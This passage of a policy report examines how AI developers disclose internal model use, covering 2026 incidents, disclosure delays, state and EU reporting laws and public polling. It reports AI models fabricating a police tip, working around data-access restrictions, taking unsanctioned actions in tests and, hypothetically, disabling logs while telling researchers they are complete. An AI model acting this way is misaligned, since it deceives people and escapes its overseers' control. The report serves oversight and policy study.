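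Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, which found no further cases of similar severity. The number is a rare indication to outsiders of how much Anthropic runs its models internally, though they can't convert it into a rate without a time period.

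On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude submitting forms on real websites and working around restrictions on access to data, among other things. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency, but left the organizations' names out of the public report, partly at their request.

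In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

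The Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records. It had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the police as calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Going by the dates, the delay was 81 days, closer to three months.

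The report showed outsiders that Anthropic had let a model act on randomly chosen live websites, with monitoring too weak to promptly catch a false statement to the police. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

### How long disclosure took

| Case | Event | Discovery | First public disclosure | Event to disclosure | Discovery to disclosure |
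|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From July 11 | Week of July 13, by Hugging Face | July 16, by Hugging Face | 5 days | A few days at most |
| OpenAI's responsibility for it | From July 11 | July 20, by OpenAI | July 21, by OpenAI | 10 days | 1 day |
| German wiki | From May 24 | June 2, by the moderator, as spam; later by OpenAI | September 4, by outside researchers and Reuters | 103 days | 94 days from the moderator's discovery; weeks from OpenAI's |
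| Anthropic's fourth hacking case | January | August, by Anthropic | September 9, by Anthropic | 7 to 8 months | 9 to 39 days |
| False police tip | July 18 | By October 7, by Anthropic | October 9, by Anthropic | 83 days | At least 2 days |

The shortest lag depended on the victim, Hugging Face, whose security team recognized an AI attack within days but couldn't tell whose AI it was. The wiki's moderator saw only spam, and the police hadn't noticed anything. An incident is therefore likely to stay hidden longer when it affects a small organization or does little damage.

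In Anthropic's January case, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part. Such a deadline might have shortened the delay with the wiki, which OpenAI knew about for weeks.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

Leaks can reveal internal use that hasn't harmed anyone. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

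An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. In the responses Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models, but this is weak confirmation at best because companies often decline to discuss unreleased products.

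With this many sources, it is very likely that the debate is real and that a fair number of employees are worried. It is much harder to tell how widespread the worry is. Alarmed employees have more reason to call a journalist than those who think the tests went well, and two dozen people are a small fraction of two companies with thousands of staff. The sources may also have been repeating the same internal document or rumor, in which case they aren't independent. Without the test results, readers can't know what "far more powerful" means or how often a model escaped control. The report also doesn't date the models, so readers can't calculate a lag.

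Some of the story doesn't rest on anonymous sources. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Anyone with the training can check the proof, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for which model produced it.

Anthropic itself had acknowledged a stronger unreleased model in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release this "Model 2" but used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. The sources in November may have meant a newer model. The August report is still better evidence about internal use, because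 Anthropic specified the work it gave the model and is accountable for the claim.

### Use that nobody outside notices

If Claude had written a useless training script on July 18 instead of a police tip, no outsider would have been affected and Anthropic would have had nobody to notify. The same is true when an agent picks a poor experiment or overlooks a mistake in a safety test. Such errors stay inside the company, though they could matter more for the next model than a police tip that ended up in a spam folder.

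Incidents reveal even less about work that goes well. The reports on Hugging Face describe in detail what a group of agents did over a few days in July, but not how much of OpenAI's ordinary research was being done by agents by then. Outsiders learned about that only in September, when OpenAI chose to publish a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays.

Incidents are also difficult to turn into a failure rate. Anthropic found four serious cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. But when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute published this result itself on August 4, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither rate applies to ordinary work at Anthropic.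 The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, whereas many of the 481 million transcripts probably came from work with no internet access.

### Whether companies are becoming more open

OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that their conduct in 2026 shows this channel improving. OpenAI came forward one day after it linked its models to Hugging Face, and it let two outside groups investigate. On September 16, it published six reports covering the previous six months, along with a framework for future reports. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected or concerning behavior. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for problems and has promised more frequent reports on its models' behavior. By comparison, OpenAI had been using GPT-4 internally for six months before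 outsiders learned of it.

Anthropic's disclosures are the stronger evidence for this view, because nobody else seemed about to expose the January case or the police tip. OpenAI's record is mixed. Hugging Face made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI released its framework 12 days after Reuters revealed that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki. The framework may still lead to earlier disclosure, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify.

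More disclosures also don't necessarily mean that companies disclose a larger share of what goes wrong. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into far more cases than the companies had publicly described. Many of those cases may be trivial or false alarms. Until the companies publish how many they confirm and how serious those are, outsiders can't tell how many real incidents go undisclosed.

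## What laws require developers to report about internal use

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to tell the public about AI used inside their companies. But California has required large developers to report on the risks of internal use since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act may impose similar duties, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that never goes on sale.

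### The case for rules that apply before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that merely possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally can put outsiders at risk. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers the company doesn't control. Most product safety rules take effect when a product reaches customers, which works for cars because an untested prototype in a locked garage endangers nobody. But testing an AI model just before release is too late to prevent these harms if the company has already used it for months. METR points out that society expects strict security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens long before anyone puts their work to use.

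Three months later, Stix and colleagues added an economic argument. AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most valuable employees, so the most profitable use of a new model may be to do their work. A leading company could use its best model to extend its lead, and might then sell less of its best AI to protect that lead. Rules triggered by a product's release would then miss more and more of the most capable systems. Stix and colleagues worry mainly that a company could lose control of AI that builds its own successors, or that a few people could gain enormous power before governments noticed.

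The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports METR's argument. The model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that takes effect only on release would never have applied to it. There is less evidence that companies hold models back to gain an advantage. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly discussed keeping future models internal, but out of fear that the models are unsafe.

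Disclosure can reveal trade secrets, and METR concedes that it can weaken security, since attackers are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of. METR therefore wants companies to publish their rules for handling risky models and to disclose dangerous capabilities, but not every detail of how the models work. Stix and colleagues prefer to share the details only with selected recipients, including government agencies and staff with security clearance. This addresses much of the concern about revealing secrets, but the public would have to trust officials to understand what they receive and act on it.

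Cost influenced California's law. After opposition to the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Cost is a fair objection to audits but a weak one to reporting, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to summarize its own risk assessments four times a year.

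### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies have three duties that concern internal use:

- They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
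- Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk. They may also choose another reasonable schedule.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The state's form asks whether the incident involved internal use.

None of this depends on whether a developer releases the model. But release still matters indirectly through the revenue threshold, because developers earn most of their money from products. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale could train a frontier model, use it only for research, and never have to file a summary.

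SB 53 also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the company deploys it. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public release. SB 53 rules out that broader reading by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

The law requires a company's published framework to explain how the company reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper criticize the law for not defining "extensively". A company could claim that months of research use don't qualify. The gap is real but smaller than they suggest, because the rule on quarterly summaries doesn't contain the word. That rule covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, even light use.

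The definition of catastrophic risk limits the summaries more. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A company could hand most of its research to AI and still have little to report if it considered such a disaster very unlikely. The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a company could leave out how many internal models it has, what they do, and how much of their work anyone checks.

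The definition of a critical safety incident is similarly narrow. Nothing published about the Hugging Face break-in suggests that it injured anyone or caused damage on that scale. The break-in could qualify only if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. This part of the definition excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but the exclusion probably wouldn't apply because OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The false tip to the Philadelphia police almost certainly falls outside the definition.

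Kwon and Casper also point out that the state has no independent way to verify a summary. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the quarterly rule.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Researchers who notice a problem but don't have that responsibility don't get these protections, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

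### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions and duties. Developers must send the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They need the office's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months, whereas in California they only have to inform the state.

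Developers in New York must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The office can share incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows this only for incident reports and employees' reports, so New York's summaries may reach more officials. New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower rules.

The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. Almost any popular product meets this test because New Yorkers use it. An internal model might not meet it if the company's researchers and computers are all outside the state. The geographic limit therefore matters mainly for internal models, which outsiders know the least about.

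Illinois followed in July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the same quarterly summaries and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

The audit is the main improvement over the other two states. Each year, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer must check whether the developer has complied with the transparency rules, including those on quarterly summaries. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The public could therefore learn that a developer had failed to file its summaries or had weak internal controls, even though the summaries themselves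 stay secret. But the law doesn't require developers to measure how much research AI does, so an audit may not mention it.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act doesn't explicitly mention internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act applies. The difficulty is that the Act starts to apply to AI models and AI systems at different points. A system combines a model with the software and permissions it needs to do something. The Act applies to a system once a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use" in the EU. It applies to a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, once a company places the model on the market.

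The most persuasive argument that internal use is covered has four steps:

1. To do research, a model needs access to the company's code and computers, so the developer builds it into a system.
2. By using that system in the EU, the developer puts it into service.
3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the beginning of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
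4. The rules on general-purpose models therefore apply, even if no customer ever uses the model.

But Recital 97 exempts a company that uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided these aren't essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer would struggle to meet the first condition if its unreleased model writes most of the code for its next product, but would have a better case if it uses the model only to suggest experiments. EU courts can use a recital to interpret the Act's articles but not to override them, so Recital 97 alone can't settle whether internal use is exempt. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

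A separate exemption covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, and Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models is product research, which doesn't qualify. Their argument seems right for a model that the company also plans to sell, but the exemption is harder to rule out for a model built only to do AI research.

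The Act applies to developers wherever they are based if they place a model on the EU market or put a system into service there (Slaughter and May, 2026), so it might not cover a model that only staff in San Francisco use. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, lists at least four readings of the Act that would cover internal use. One depends on whether people in the EU use the system's output, so sending research results to a European office could be enough.

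A code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, details what developers must report. It covers research automation more directly than any of the three state laws. In a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. But the report is due when the model goes on the market, and it goes to officials, whereas California's reports on new models are public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

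| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for internal-use duties | Model above 10^26 calculations and revenue above $500 million | Same, if the model is at least partly in New York | Same as California | Placing a model on the market, which may include some internal use |
| Content | Framework, risk summaries, incidents | Same, plus registration | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Safety framework, Model Report, serious incidents |
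| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; framework is public | Department of Financial Services; framework is public | State emergency agency, and the attorney general for incidents; framework and redacted audit are public | AI Office |
| Deadline | Summaries every 3 months; incidents in 15 days | Summaries every 3 months; incidents in 72 hours | Summaries every 3 months; incidents in 72 hours | Model Report at market entry; incidents in 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
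| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

In all three states, a developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

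### Six months of research with an unreleased model

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes training a model above the threshold in December 2026. From January to June 2027, its researchers in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin use the model to write training code and choose experiments. Nobody outside the company has access to it, and nothing goes visibly wrong.

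California would receive two quarterly summaries of the company's assessments of the risks from internal use. Each summary might comply if it said in a sentence or two that the company had assessed its research models and found the catastrophic risk to be low. New York and Illinois would get the same summaries, along with registration documents that identify the company, its main owners and whom to contact. Illinois publishes a list of registered developers, but it doesn't include their models.

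The company's duties in the EU would depend on how Recital 97 is read. If the Dublin researchers' use counts as placing the model on the market, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes this use. If it doesn't, the company has to send nothing for this model. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general safety framework for internal systems, because the code requires the detailed report only when a model is placed on the market. That is a realistic prediction of what companies will send, but it fits poorly with Kwon and Casper's argument that most internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

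The public would probably learn nothing about the model. People could read the company's framework, which describes how it handles internal models in general. But all three states exempt the summaries from public records requests. The first Illinois audit, in 2028, might cover only that year.

If the company began selling the model in July 2027, it would have to publish a report with the release date, intended uses and summaries of its risk assessments. The three states don't require this report to cover what the model did in the previous six months. The EU's code does, so European officials would learn about that work six months after it began.

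Suppose that in April the model switches off its own activity logs and tells a researcher that the logs are complete. The company must decide whether this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the company decides that it does, it must notify New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days. If it attributes the episode to a badly worded instruction, it doesn't have to report it. California's yearly incident report, due by January 1, 2028, would go to the legislature and governor more than eight months after the event and would not name the company.

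Internal models also keep changing after they are assessed. A company might assess a model in January, then train it on the company's code and connect it to more tools every week. By March, the model can do far more than it could when the company assessed it, but Kwon and Casper warn that no single change may seem important enough to trigger a new disclosure. The quarterly schedule limits how long this can go unreported, but only if the company repeats its assessment.

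### What the laws have produced so far

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months. A large developer following the default schedule should have sent California at least three summaries by now, but none appears to be public. The state's first yearly incident report is due by January 1, 2027. It will include only critical safety incidents, so it doesn't have to cover how companies use AI in ordinary research.

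The frameworks are public, but major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, as the California Legislature acknowledged in the law. Pistillo quotes one threshold from Google DeepMind's framework, which asks whether a model can automate the work of any of the company's research teams at a similar cost. Such thresholds don't show how much of a developer's research is already done by AI.

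The most concrete figures come from disclosures that no AI law required, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic published on research automation in September. Securities law has arguably led to more disclosure than SB 53 has, since Anthropic told investors how much of its code Claude writes and that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### The White House commitments

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards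 for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. So the companies are supposed to choose auditors before they know the standards. Auditors could still start by checking whether each company follows its own policies.

The accord goes further than the state laws in one respect, since outside auditors should start work a year before Illinois requires them. But the deadline is only a promise, so a company that misses it doesn't break the law. State law could make some of the accord's promises binding. In California, a large developer faces a penalty if it doesn't follow its published framework, so a company that included the audit in its framework would have to carry it out.

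Federal standards could also replace state rules. California and New York may accept an equivalent federal law or guidance document in place of their own rules on incident reports, although developers using this option in New York must still send the state copies of their federal reports (Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the arrangement). Illinois would treat a developer that met such a standard as complying with its whole act, provided the standard also required independent audits. If the standards due in January covered audits and incident reports, they could conceivably qualify, and Illinois might then stop receiving quarterly summaries as well.

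### Proposals to go further

OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking of progress toward recursive self-improvement. This would address the biggest gap in the state laws, which require companies to report on the risk of disaster but not on how much of their research AI does. It would also cover companies that now publish nothing. But the government would first have to choose what to measure, because if each company picked its own measure, the results would be no easier to compare than the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in September.

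In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

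Evaluators on site could notice changes between quarterly reports and ask about systems that a summary left out. METR has done similar work at Anthropic, but by invitation and subject to redactions. If a law required the arrangement, a company couldn't end it just because the findings were embarrassing. The waiting period would also require the government to find out when internal use begins, a date that none of the state laws requires companies to report.

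A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and the model itself. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying models that don't comply. Kwon and Casper point out that the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't affect a developer that never released its model.

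David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain, often by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Anthropic could well benefit from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, and a company that helps design an inspection system may steer it away from its own weak points. The criticism applies more to the requirements to get permission to train and to wait, which could entrench the companies that already have the strongest models, than to a duty to report internal use. That duty would mostly burden those companies, especially if it kept the states' $500 million threshold.

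That threshold protects newcomers, but it also leaves out well-funded developers with no products. Lawmakers could close this gap by also covering companies that spend more than a certain amount on computing power, which developers need even if they sell nothing.

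## What the public knows and thinks about AI used inside developers

Legislators are more likely to tighten the rules on developers' internal use of AI if voters care about it. The claim that this use is largely invisible to the public could mean three things. People may not have heard of it. They may have heard of it but rarely think about it, which pollsters call low salience. Or they may have no opinion even when a pollster describes it to them. These do not always occur together, since someone who has never thought about the matter may still tell a pollster that AI needs an "off switch".

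### What people have heard

Early in 2026, nearly eight in ten Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February, up from 33% in 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI.

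That last figure is a poor guide to what people know. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, scored adults on what they knew about current AI. People who claimed expertise or used AI often had views similar to those of low scorers.

No major pollster appears to have asked Americans whether they have heard that AI does part of developers' research, or that developers use models they haven't released. The closest question came from Napolitan News Service (2026), which asked 1,000 registered voters in March 2026 how closely they had been following news about AI programs used by the US government. 15% answered "very closely", 38% "somewhat closely", and 41% "not very" or "not at all". Awareness of developers' internal AI use is probably lower, because most people know much less about Anthropic than about the federal government.

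A good awareness question would have to discourage guessing. When Gallup let employees say they didn't know whether their employer had adopted AI, 23% did so. A pollster could also ask about an invented development and count how many people claim to have heard of it. Pollsters would need to ask outside the United States too, since all the polls discussed here are American.

### What people consider important

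The best-known measure of which issues are on the public's mind is an open-ended question that Gallup asks every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked a random sample of 1,200 adults by telephone, and fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology". By September the share was 1%, according to Gallup's table of monthly results, *Most Important Problem*, while 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

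Someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts as an economic problem. But only 1% gave that answer in September, so even if all of them had AI in mind, AI would be the top problem for about 2% of Americans. Gallup began its September interviews on September 1, so many people probably answered before Anthropic published its automation figures on September 17.

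Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This may be compatible with Gallup's September table, where the environment and abortion also got 1% each and guns got less than 0.5%. AI could outrank all three and still be far behind the economy.

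Jobs are among people's main worries about AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) describes a March poll in which 65% of Americans also opposed an AI data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

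Data centers are the part of AI development most visible to outsiders. But neighbors can't tell from the noise whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or running agents that write code for the next model.

### The elections of November 2026

The midterm elections took place less than two months after OpenAI and Anthropic published how much AI contributes to their research. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Voters can encounter all three issues in their daily lives, and none concerns how developers themselves use AI.

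This is good evidence that campaigns expected the subject to win few votes, but weaker evidence that voters knew nothing about it. Candidates prefer issues on which they can promise something, and local officials can turn down a data center but can't inspect a model inside Anthropic. Neither party had much of an advantage on AI either. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

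The newsletter Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favor safety rules did well. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed almost 6,200 people and found that Americans said they were willing to vote against candidates over their positions on AI. But this is easy to tell a pollster, and when people vote they also weigh other issues, such as the cost of living.

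### What people answer when asked

Polls that ask about advanced AI find a worried public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports one of the more rigorous polls, run in September by *The Associated Press* and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, with participants from a randomly recruited panel. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll from around the same time that asked whether AI could destroy humanity, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers similar topics. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses answers to Blue Rose Research's questions about the futures that AI companies describe as success. The questions that come closest to AI use inside developers are in *AI Toplines* (2026) from the AI Policy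 Institute, which polls on AI regulation.

| Sponsor and source | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP and NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Politico (Landymore) | September 2026; over 2,000 adults | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds see at least a moderate chance |
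| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30, 2026; adults | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Blue Rose Research (Teslo) | Published November 28, 2026; just over 2,000 adults | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Not building AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% agree |

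None of these questions mentions AI building AI. The last one covers building a model as well as releasing it, so it would apply to a prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face. But it asked people to agree or disagree with a statement without giving any argument against it. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), three proposals for testing or reviewing models got between 59% and 71% support in questions that gave both supporters' and opponents' arguments.

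The institute also asked whether safety reviews should be voluntary or required, and 65% chose required. That option would require companies to submit their most advanced models "before releasing them to the public", so it wouldn't cover models they never release. Voters may assume that such a rule covers every powerful model, or they may not care about models that stay inside the company. The poll doesn't show which, because all its questions on government review are about models that will be released.

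Another item described a bill to protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks, and included the argument that employees are often the only people with direct knowledge of safety problems. The bill had 69% support. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

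Most people would therefore probably say yes if a pollster asked whether developers should disclose how much of their research AI does. On its own, though, that answer would mean little. Large majorities support almost any safety rule that a pollster describes, and the size of the majority depends heavily on the alternatives. Consider how many Americans want to halt AI:

- 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing, in the Blue Rose poll.
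- 48% agreed in the Politico poll that AI is now advanced enough to pause development.
- 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, when Quinnipiac offered four options. Another 47% chose slowing down.

Many of those who would push the button probably want AI to slow down and chose the only option that would slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A question about internal use would also need several realistic options, such as confidential reports to officials, public reports, or inspectors inside the company.

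### Five explanations for the lack of attention

The most obvious explanation is that people have no contact with AI used inside developers. In *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* (1978), the communication researcher Harold Zucker distinguished obtrusive issues, which people meet directly, from unobtrusive ones, which they know only through the news. He compared television news with Gallup polls and found that public concern tended to follow the amount of coverage for unobtrusive issues such as pollution, but not for obtrusive ones such as the cost of living, because people could judge prices for themselves.

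Internal use is an extremely unobtrusive issue. Zucker's distinction predicts that few people will worry about it while coverage is light, that concern could rise quickly after weeks of prominent stories, and that it will fade when reporters move on. The themes of the midterm campaigns fit this prediction well. But two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, even though nobody has encountered a superintelligent AI. People can therefore worry about something they have never encountered if it keeps coming up in the news or in movies such as *The Terminator*, which Ron Theusch, a truck driver, mentioned in an interview with Ortutay and Sanders.

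Researchers could test the explanation by counting stories about AI research automation each week and comparing the count with answers to a repeated open-ended question. Nobody appears to have published such a count, or figures on internet searches, for the weeks around the September disclosures.

A second possibility is that internal use has no identifiable victim. Theusch's main worry about AI is losing his own job, and he can picture driverless trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night. It is much harder to picture whom an AI-designed experiment at OpenAI might hurt. Even the incidents of 2026 mostly took up people's time, as with the moderator who spent his evenings deleting posts from a German wiki. Researchers could test this explanation by showing some people the moderator's story and others a statistic about the same incident, then asking both groups how much the issue worries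 them.

The measures may also be too unfamiliar for readers to understand and remember easily. To understand that OpenAI used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a reader has to learn what an agent-workday is and why it doesn't measure progress. The share of code written by AI is much easier to grasp, and it made headlines, though with some loss of accuracy. The 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) refers to code for all of Anthropic's production software, much of which isn't part of Claude. If this explanation is right, people who read a fact in plain terms should remember more of it a week later than people who read it in technical terms.

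Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for 2026 than for earlier years. OpenAI and Anthropic published their main figures, so secrecy can't be why these figures played so little part in the campaigns. It could still matter indirectly, because companies withhold the names, places and decisions that a reporter needs to turn a percentage into a story. If California's first yearly report on critical safety incidents, due by January 1, 2027, contains something serious and public awareness still doesn't change, that would be modest evidence that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle.

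Disclosure also achieves little if people don't believe it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. However, only 26% in the Politico poll dismissed the leaders' warnings about existential risk as marketing, which suggests that many people who distrust these leaders still take their warnings seriously.

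Finally, the public may be more aware than polls have shown. Gaps in polling can't explain Gallup's 1%, since respondents could name anything, but they do explain why nobody knows how many Americans have heard of AI research automation. Pollsters also create news when they publish results, so an issue they ignore gets somewhat less coverage.

For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions about AI aloud in March and April. Searching the existing transcripts would be an inexpensive way to check how many people mentioned AI that builds AI. Most of the year's disclosures came after the survey, so repeating it could show whether those disclosures changed that number.

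Of the five explanations, lack of contact probably accounts for the most, because it covers both what campaigns talked about and what they left out. Unfamiliar measures may explain why fear of AI in general spread much further than the facts about AI research.

### How far the news of 2026 traveled

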